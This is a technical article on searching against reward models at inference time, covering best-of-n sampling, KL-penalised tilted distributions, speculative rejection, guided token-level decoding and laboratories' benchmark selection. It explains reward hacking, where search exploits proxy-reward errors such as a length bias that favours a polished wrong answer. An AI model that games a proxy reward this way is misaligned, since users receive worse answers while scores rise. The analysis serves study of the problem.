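# Searching over prompts and decoding strategies against a reward model

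## What is searched, and what the reward model scores

Searching against a reward model is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing its weights. A program generates many candidate responses, or tries many prompts or many ways of continuing a partial response. A second model, the reward model, gives each candidate a numerical score, and the program keeps those that score highly. The extra computation happens when the model is used rather than in a training run. Some of these methods also work on models whose weights the user cannot access.

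A language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns every possible response y a probability p(y | x), which it builds up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A program generates text by drawing a token, appending it to the prompt, and repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. This is equivalent to drawing a whole response y to the prompt x from p(y | x). The base model, also called the reference policy in the literature on training, is the model whose weights stay fixed during a search.

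A response's probability is a poor guide to its quality, so a useful search needs a different score. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, recount that exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty string. They compare this to flipping a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time, where the most probable run of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is nothing like a typical run.

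### Where search can act

With the weights fixed, a program can still change the prompt, the choices made during generation, and the selection among finished responses. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division, calling the stages pre-decoding, in-decoding and post-decoding, but it also covers many methods that don't involve a reward model.

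Changing the prompt changes the whole distribution p(y | x). A program can rewrite an instruction or add worked examples, then keep the wording whose responses score best. A program can also intervene during generation by altering the next-token probabilities or dropping a half-written response in favour of a more promising one. Selection leaves the distribution unchanged. Its simplest version, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses and returns the highest-scoring one.

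Prompt search and selection require only sending text to the model and reading its output, so they work through a commercial interface. Changing token choices usually also requires the model's next-token probabilities. Welleck and colleagues note that providers increasingly withhold these probabilities, partly for security.

Selection has the longest history. Before large language models, researchers in parsing, speech recognition and machine translation had one model propose a list of candidates and another reorder it, which they called reranking. A 1997 parsing paper, *A Linear Observed Time Statistical Parser Based on Maximum Entropy Models*, argued for this by measuring how accurate its parser would be if a perfect chooser picked from its top candidates. Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, reordered parses using extra features of the whole tree,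 and Och, Gildea and colleagues, in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, picked translations from a candidate list by a weighted combination of features. Later work based the score on human judgement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes asking people to pick the best of four responses and fitting a reward model to their choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, scaled this up to 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had a web-browsing model write 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers over the same model's unselected answers 68 percent of the time, and over those by human demonstrators 56 percent of the time.

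### Training a reward model

People find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. The training data for a reward model therefore usually consist of a prompt, a response that a person chose, and a response that the person rejected. To turn such choices into scores, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

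P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure for training a reward model. Engineers start from a language model and add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single score, r. They run the chosen and the rejected response through the network and compute the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, usually in a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Pairs that the model already orders correctly with confidence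 contribute little, because the slope of the loss equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. Nakano and colleagues also kept ties and labelled them as a 50 percent preference.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability and no loss, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the zero point can also differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 on one question and 1 on another therefore isn't evidence that the model answered the first one better. Stiennon and colleagues set zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ranking candidates for a single prompt needs no such convention, since shifting all their scores equally doesn't change the order. The size of a point does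 have a fixed meaning, because under the formula a one-point lead always corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from its training comparisons. It agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9 percent). The model was also sensitive to meaning. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it gave the original the higher score in 97.2 percent of cases. But it favored longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model gave the improved version the higher score only 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred that version 76.4 percent of the time.

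### Proxy reward, true reward and checkers

That bias is one example of the gap between the proxy reward, which is the score a search maximises, and the true reward, which is the quality the user actually wants. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this distinction. Nobody can usually observe the true reward, so experimenters approximate it with human judgements, known correct answers, or a stronger "gold" reward model that they treat as the truth.

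Human labels can contain errors before any reward model is fitted. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier project in which labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In response, they trained and monitored their labelers, who then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time). The fitted model adds further errors. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, write the true reward as the proxy plus an error term, and argue that the error on the response the search picks matters, rather than the average error. A search can gain proxy reward by finding responses that the model overrates, which is called reward hacking.

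Unlike a reward model fitted to people's preferences, a checker follows a fixed procedure and returns pass or fail. A unit test runs a program and compares its output with the expected one, and a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, so a wrong proof cannot pass by being long or sounding confident. A checker's score can still miss the goal if the specification is flawed. A faulty program can pass a thin set of tests, and a valid proof can establish a misstated theorem. Liu and colleagues add that checkers exist only where an objective check is possible, as in mathematics and coding, and that they capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out tone, style and helpfulness. Where a checker does apply, the main difficulty is finding rare successes rather than estimating preferences.

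Many papers use "verifier" for a neural network that predicts whether a solution is correct. Such a network belongs with reward models, because it learned from labelled examples and makes mistakes that a search can find.

### The objective and its solution

If the proxy reward is reliable only near the kind of text on which it was trained, a search should gain reward without straying too far from the base model. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a search procedure that returns response y with probability π(y), it is

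KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses. (The prompt x stays fixed from here on, and the notation drops it.) The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A procedure that always returns one particular response, to which the base model gave probability 1/10, lies log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats away; for a one-in-a-million response the figure is 13.8.

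The standard objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ p).

The penalty subtracts β reward points for each nat. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty in training to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw during its own training.

The best π has an exact formula, which takes a few lines to derive. Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit under one sum:

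J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The quantities p(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β). This gives a proper distribution,

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and substituting it into the sum yields

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = q, so q is the unique optimum. This q, known as the tilted distribution, is the base model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. It approaches the base model as β grows and concentrates on the highest-scoring response as β shrinks towards zero. The comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scores, but this does not affect q, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the base model's odds between two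 responses by the Bradley-Terry model's predicted odds that a person would prefer one to the other.

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc, and the base model can give only three responses. An evasive one ("it depends on conditions") has probability 0.60 and score 0. A short, correct one (about 85 °C) has probability 0.30 and score 1. A long, polished, wrong one (95 °C) has probability 0.10 and score 2, because the reward model is biased towards length. At β = 1 the reweighted values are 0.60 × 1 = 0.600, 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.10 × 7.389 = 0.739. They add up to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

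| | Base model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive (score 0) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Correct (score 1) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Polished but wrong (score 2) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Expected proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the tilted distribution achieves J = 1.06 − 0.30 ≈ 0.77, which equals log Z, as derived. The unchanged base model achieves 0.50, and always returning the polished answer achieves 2 − 2.30 = −0.30. If the true reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, its expected value is the "Correct" row, which rises from 0.30 to 0.38 and then falls to zero while the proxy reward keeps rising.

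Z is easy to compute for three responses. But a real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over all of them. Generating token by token does not avoid the problem because, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, the exact tilted probability of even a single next token involves a sum over every possible continuation. Estimating Z from samples is unreliable when β is small, because rare responses make up most of it. In the example at β = 0.5, the polished answer supplies 66 percent of Z but appears in only one draw out of ten.

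Rejection sampling, a classical technique that Welleck and colleagues describe, samples exactly from q without computing Z. The program draws a response from the base model, accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), where R is an upper bound on the score, and otherwise tries again. The example needs 3.4 draws on average at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. But a reward model's output often has no known upper bound, and the average number of draws grows exponentially with the distance between the scores and the assumed bound. If nearly all responses score ten points below R, the program needs about 22,000 draws per accepted response at β = 1. Practical methods instead approximate q or target another distribution that takes less computation to sample.

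## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling fixes the number of draws in advance, so its cost is predictable and it needs no upper bound on the score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a number n.
2. Draw n responses to the same prompt independently from the base model.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Return the response with the highest score, breaking any tie at random.

Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling all of them doesn't change which response is selected. With n = 1, best-of-n sampling is ordinary generation from the base model.

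### The distribution of the winning response

For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Because the draws are independent, all n of them score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two responses share a score, the difference is the probability that y itself wins:

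πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and build their other results on it. In the Mont Blanc example, F is 0.60 for the evasive response, 0.90 for the correct one and 1 for the polished but wrong one. With n = 4, their selection probabilities are 0.60⁴ = 0.13, 0.90⁴ − 0.60⁴ = 0.53 and 1 − 0.90⁴ = 0.34. With n = 16, the probability is below 0.001 for the evasive response, 0.19 for the correct one and 0.81 for the polished but wrong one. The correct response is most likely to be selected at n = 4 and becomes less likely as n increases further, while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also reports this pattern for real models on school mathematics problems.

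A real model has so many possible responses that the score is close to continuous. Each response then has a percentile u = F(y), the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. For a single draw from the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws lies below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is the derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the base model's probability of a response by n uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, a response at the top becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

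The win rate against the base model follows directly. A response at percentile u beats a fresh draw with probability u, and averaging over the winner's density gives

∫₀¹ u · n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1).

The same result follows without calculus. If best-of-n gets n of n + 1 draws and the base model gets the other, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). By the same argument, best-of-m beats best-of-k with probability m/(m + k). These win rates are measured with the proxy reward model.

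The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier:

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where the second integral equals −1/n.

| n | Proxy win rate, no ties | KL by the formula (nats) | Exact KL in the Mont Blanc example (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.62 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 2.30 |

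Going from 64 draws to 1,000 adds 1.4 percentage points of win rate and 2.7 nats of divergence by the formula.

### When the KL formula is exact

The derivation treats scores as continuous, so no response comes up twice. Stiennon and colleagues, and several later papers, used log n − (n − 1)/n as if it held for any language model. Beirami and colleagues proved that when the set of responses is finite, the formula is only an upper bound. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the base model are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is no more than 0.008 nats at n = 64, but the limit rises to about 2 nats at n = 1,000.

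For prompts with few plausible answers, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose the base model gives one of two responses with equal probability, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the preferred response with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate levels off at 75 percent, because half of the base model's draws tie with the winner. In general, the divergence levels off at log(1/ε), where ε is the probability that the base model gives the highest-scoring response. When Beirami and colleagues asked a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around n = 20.

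They propose an estimate that takes ε to be the base model's probability of whichever response won:

(1 − s) [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + s log(s/ε), with s = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here, s is the chance that the response turns up at least once in n draws. In the two-response case with n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, the exact value is 0.46 and the old formula gives 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is never too low on average. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. Published plots that used the old formula overstate how far best-of-n moves from the base model, so its real trade-off is at least as good as they show.

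### Near-optimality for proxy win rate

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which procedure wins most often against the base model at a given KL divergence. A response at percentile u wins with probability u, so a procedure's win rate is the average percentile of its responses. The tilted distribution maximises average reward under a KL penalty, and the same solution maximises win rate when the percentile replaces the reward. The optimal procedure therefore multiplies the base model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where a larger c allows more divergence.

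Best-of-n uses n uⁿ⁻¹ instead, which is nearly as good. At n = 2, it wins 66.7 percent of the time with a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, while the optimal procedure wins 67.6 percent of the time at the same divergence. This gap is the largest for any n. Beirami and colleagues found similarly close results in an example with only three responses, although the two methods gave those responses quite different probabilities.

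The result depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. If it gives longer answers higher scores, best-of-n is a nearly optimal way of making answers longer. Win rate also counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. When the size of the lead matters, the distribution tilted by the original scores gives the highest expected proxy reward for its KL divergence. KL divergence is also an incomplete measure of change. In experiments with trained models, Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect.

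### Finding rare responses

Best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, and a response with probability zero stays at zero. If one draw produces the needed response with probability ε, then n draws include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the base model gives a response with probability ε, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. This chance reaches 95 percent at n = log 0.05 / log(1 − ε), or roughly 3/ε when ε is small. That means 29 draws for a response the model gives one time in ten, 299 for one time in a hundred, and about three million for one time in a million. On average, the response takes 1/ε draws to appear.

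Best-of-n sampling can require many samples when solutions are long. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, a full attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries on average. A 95 percent chance of getting at least one correct solution requires about 3,070 attempts. The reward model must also rank the correct solution above all the failures in the batch.

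The samples also need to differ. If the model almost always writes the same answer, increasing n mostly adds copies. Engineers control the variety partly through the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the next-token probabilities when raised and sharpens them when lowered.

### WebGPT

OpenAI's 2021 WebGPT project applied best-of-n to long answers that required research. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on about 6,000 demonstrations by people who answered questions with a text-based browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. The fine-tuned models searched the web, quoted passages and wrote answers with references. The researchers also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between answers, used about 16,000 to train reward models and kept the rest for evaluation.

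For best-of-n, the model did the whole task 4, 16 or 64 times, including the browsing. Different attempts could visit different websites, so selecting an attempt partly meant choosing among sources. The researchers set the temperature to 0.8 after tests with human judges.

When humans judged the largest model's answers, the selected ones (n = 64) had a win rate of 68 percent over the unselected ones. This is well below the reward model's own preference of 98.5 percent in the table above, so a high score is only partial evidence of what a person will prefer. The selected answers also beat the top-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time, after the researchers removed the references to make the two harder to tell apart. The researchers gave more weight to the 56 percent result against their own demonstrators, because Reddit answers differ in style and people on Reddit ask for original, simplified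 explanations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75 percent of the largest model's answers were true and 54 percent were both true and informative.

Nakano and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Judges preferred its answers to the original model's 58 percent of the time, but adding best-of-n to it gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. They suggest several reasons. Repeated attempts use more computation and let the system choose among the websites visited with hindsight. The reward model was trained mostly on the kind of answers that best-of-n selects. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's outputs less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

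They then asked how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more attempts. Efficient combinations included 4 attempts for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion, and 64 for one with 175 billion. At each budget, choosing the best of several attempts was generally worthwhile, but using a very large n was not.

### The cost of parallel draws

The n draws are independent, so they can run in parallel. With enough hardware, the user waits little longer than for a single response. Memory is the usual limit, because the hardware stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in every unfinished response. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could fit 120 responses at a time on one 80-gigabyte H100 processor. Best-of-3,840 would need 32 of these processors, or 32 rounds on one. They put practical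 values of n at 4 to 128, and say that matching the best training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000.

Their method, speculative rejection, exploits the fact that memory is mostly empty when the responses are short. It works as follows:

1. Start as many responses as the processor can hold at the beginning, which may be several thousand.
2. Generate until memory is nearly full.
3. Score all the partial responses with the reward model and drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, such as half.
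4. Continue with the survivors, repeating the cut whenever memory fills up again.
5. Return the finished response with the highest score.

Dropping responses early works only if early scores predict final ones. In one test, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to a request for help with hacking a bank account and scored them after 256 tokens and again when complete. The score of a response that opened with a refusal rose from 2.92 to 8.19, while the score of one that began to explain how hackers work rose from −1.88 to only −0.50. An ideal cutoff would have saved 85.5 percent of the tokens without losing the response with the highest final score. Nobody knows that cutoff in advance, so the method drops a fixed share of responses instead.

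On a set of general instructions, speculative rejection on one processor reached proxy scores for which best-of-n needed 16 to 32. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the responses with those from best-of-120:

| Win rate against best-of-120 | Processors | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 4 | 61.3% | 58.9% | 50.5% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 32 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
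| Speculative rejection | 1 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

Under the reward model, best-of-3,840 should beat best-of-120 about 97 percent of the time, since 3,840/3,960 = 0.97. GPT-4 Turbo favored best-of-3,840 by a much smaller margin, so most of the extra proxy reward did not carry over to a different judge. Speculative rejection helped the instruction-tuned Llama model least, because its responses were short and memory rarely filled up.

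In another experiment, each response's score was the average log-probability that the model itself assigned to its tokens. Speculative rejection was 12 to 77 times as fast as best-of-3,840, depending on the model. The highest figure is partly due to an inefficient implementation of Mistral-7B in the standard software used for the comparison.

Reward models are trained on complete responses, so in its first round the method may also reject a response that starts poorly but would have ended well. Sun and colleagues expect the reliability of early scores to vary between prompts, and suggest adjusting the share of responses rejected for each prompt.

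### Choosing n for each prompt

Best-of-n with a fixed n draws as many responses for an easy question as for a hard one. Beirami and colleagues analysed the simplest adaptive rule, which draws responses one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of the base model's responses reaches the threshold, the rule takes 1/w draws on average. It returns a random member of the top fraction w, which gives a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a proxy win rate of 1 − w/2.

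With w = 1/4, the threshold rule takes four draws on average and wins 87.5 percent of the time, at a divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 also takes four draws and wins only 80 percent of the time, but its divergence is 0.64 nats. Best-of-10 wins 90.9 percent of the time at about the same divergence as the threshold rule (1.40 nats). The threshold rule therefore gains more proxy reward than best-of-n for the same number of draws, but less for the same divergence.

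The zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, so the same threshold may be easy to reach on one prompt and impossible on another. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses a further risk on hard prompts. Suppose every response to a prompt is bad, and the reward model wrongly passes 1 percent of bad responses. After 64 draws, the chance that at least one has passed is 47 percent. The paper's method samples in small batches and decides after each batch whether to stop. One configuration adapts a series of calibrated thresholds to control false acceptances, and another stops early to save time.

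A method can adapt how a model uses its computation as well as how many samples it draws. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning & test-time compute*, Snell and colleagues (2024) adapted the use of computation to each prompt, and their method was more than four times as efficient as plain best-of-n.

### Use by AI laboratories

Several laboratories have published benchmark results that rely on selecting among parallel attempts. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 74 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem. *Reasoning & test-time compute* reports that taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83 percent, and re-ranking 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

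Anthropic described similar experiments when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes the company as saying that its researchers sampled several independent lines of thought and chose among them without knowing the true answer. The ways to choose that Anthropic listed were majority voting, a second language model that checks the work, and a learned scoring function.

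When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it reported additional results for which an "internal scoring model" had picked the best of several samples. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* quotes Anthropic's note, which covers two coding and computer-use benchmarks, a science test and the AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, selection raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5 to 79.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7 to 80.2 percent, according to Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark*. Interconnects called the presentation arguably misleading because users could not access the version that produced the reported scores.

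According to the method note in Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company sampled multiple attempts in parallel, discarded code changes that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This method scored 82.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against an average of 77.2 percent for single attempts, so selection removed about a fifth of the failures. Anthropic did not disclose the number of attempts, the scoring model's design or training data, or how much of the gain came from discarding changes that failed the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much computation the method added per problem, or whether the scoring model resembles a reward model trained on human preferences or a predictor of test results.

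Academic groups have published more detailed methods for the same benchmark. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab sampled ten candidate code changes per problem, each with a test written by the model. It kept the three changes that passed the most of these tests, then had a model choose the final one in a separate multi-step procedure.

The reference page *SWE-bench* lists a score of 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials in the standard configuration. Anthropic's 2026 results for the model did not rely on selecting the best of several samples.

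## Guiding generation token by token

Best-of-n applies the reward model only after the base model has finished writing. Guided decoding uses a predicted reward during generation to adjust each token's probability before sampling. This makes promising openings more likely from the first token, so the program relies less on a large batch happening to contain a good response.

### The value of a prefix

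The tilted distribution gives each response the probability q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. To sample from it one token at a time, a program needs the probability that token v follows a prefix s. Let sv stand for the prefix with v added, and let W(s) be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's possible completions of s. The responses that begin with s have a total tilted probability of p(s) W(s) / Z. Dividing the total for sv by the total for s gives

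q(v | s) = p(v | s) W(sv) / W(s).

Z has cancelled, and W(s) is the same for every candidate v. Setting V(s) = β log W(s) turns the rule into

q(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) exp(V(sv)/β).

Each token's new probability is therefore its base probability times the exponentiated soft value V of the prefix it would create, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. V equals the score r(y) for a finished response and β log Z for the empty prefix. The rule is exact, but it requires a value for every prefix the program might extend.

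The soft value is never lower than the ordinary expected reward, which is the average of r(y) over the same completions, because exponentiating gives extra weight to rare completions with high scores. The two are nearly equal when β is large. As β shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the best score reachable from the prefix.

In the Mont Blanc example, suppose the short, correct answer begins with "About", while the evasive answer and the polished, wrong one both begin with "Water". At β = 0.5, the exact weight of "About" is 0.30 × exp(1/0.5) = 2.22, and that of "Water" is 0.70 × exp(1.08/0.5) = 6.06.

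| First token | Base probability | Expected reward | Soft value | Probability using expected reward | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| "Water" | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

One in seven completions that start with "Water" scores 2, which is enough for the exact rule to favour "Water", while the expected-reward rule favours "About". When used for the whole generation, the expected-reward rule returns the polished, wrong answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent under the tilted distribution. The lower rate is better only because the high score is a mistake. If the rare completion were a correct proof, the expected-reward rule would often miss it.

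Many methods nevertheless use expected reward, which is easier to estimate from samples. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved that the expected-reward rule is optimal for an objective that weighs the gain from the next token, assuming the base model writes the rest, against the KL divergence of that one choice. They describe this objective as more restrictive than the one for whole responses.

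### Why ordinary reward models misjudge prefixes

A standard reward model supplies neither kind of value. Its training uses only the output at the last token of a complete response, which does not make its outputs at earlier tokens meaningful. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured the effect on seven models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The standard models picked the preferred of two complete responses 84 to 94 percent of the time, but only 48 to 60 percent of the time when given just the first half of each, where guessing would give 50 percent.

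A program could instead finish the response several times for each candidate token and average the scores. With ten candidates and five completions of each, a 500-token response would take 25,000 completions.

A network that predicts the average directly takes much less compute to use, but it is hard to train. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, point out that all the prefixes of a response share one final reward, even if the response went wrong halfway. The network must also learn both what earns a high reward and how the language model will continue. Their network, which they built for reinforcement learning, takes other scored attempts at the same prompt as input. Using it for decoding would require generating those attempts first.

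### Predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, started from Bayes' rule. To generate text with an attribute a, such as formality, they multiplied each token's base probability by the probability that the finished text will have the attribute:

p(v | s, a) ∝ p(v | s) × P(a | sv).

This is a special case of the exact rule. If the reward is zero for texts with the attribute and minus infinity for all others, then W(sv) at β = 1 is P(a | sv). Yang and Klein trained a small classifier on every prefix of each example, labelling each prefix with the attribute of the complete text. To save time, they considered only the base model's 200 most probable tokens at each step.

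In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. The classifier's forecasts helped with planning. For example, when a line had to rhyme with "fear" after exactly ten syllables, the program wrote "pretty" before "clear" to reach the right length. It met all the conditions 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned model and zero for GPT-2 alone. The automatic checker passed only 45 percent of Shakespeare's own lines. In another test, human judges marked 74 percent of the guided texts as on topic, compared with 45 percent for PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the model's internal activations by gradient steps.

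Mudgal and colleagues extended the idea from attributes to general rewards and compared two ways of training the value function. The first, which follows Yang and Klein, samples complete responses from the base model and trains the function to predict the final score from every prefix. The second uses the fact that a prefix's expected reward equals the average expected reward after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It therefore moves each prediction towards the average of the network's own predictions one token later, and only the last prediction towards the real score. The second method can learn from responses that the base model did not write.

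Token-level guidance had mixed results. When the reward was the length of the response, it gained more reward for a given KL divergence than models trained by reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger model, it improved little on those baselines, possibly because the value functions were too inaccurate. They agreed with human preferences on about 63 percent of test pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model they learned from.

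### Scoring prefixes with a reward model

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a reward model from the start to score prefixes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. After each token, the model learned to predict the whole comment's rating, with later predictions counting for more in the loss. During generation, the method adds a multiple of the predicted reward to the base model's logits (its unnormalised log-probabilities) for the most probable tokens. Applied to GPT-2 Large, it produced the lowest average toxicity of all the methods compared, including several that retrain the language model. Google's Perspective API, an outside classifier, scored the toxicity.

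Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used an ordinary reward model without the special training. At each step, they applied it to the prefix plus each of the ten most probable next tokens, added the weighted reward to the base model's own score for that token, and chose the token with the highest total. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average reward was 19.56 percent higher than when the program always took the most probable token. But the same reward model both guided the search and measured the gain. GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the baseline's in 64.33 percent of 300 comparisons. Against ordinary top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable tokens, the figure was 54.33 percent. Since ties count in the method's favour, this is weak evidence of an advantage.

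The method works at all because its reward model gives some information about prefixes and the base model's probabilities keep the text coherent. But Nikulkov's measurements suggest that the token-level signal is very noisy.

### Rewards that factorise over tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, changed the form of the reward model instead. Theirs is itself a language model, π, and its score for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives the tokens:

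r(y) = log π(y₁) + log π(y₂ | y₁) + log π(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

It trains on the same comparisons and with the same kind of loss as an ordinary reward model, but every token now has its own term. After training on harmlessness comparisons, "respect" and "kind" scored higher than "ignore" and "cruel" in answers about dealing with people who disagree. Generation follows the rule

new probability of v ∝ p(v | s) × π(v | s)^(1/β).

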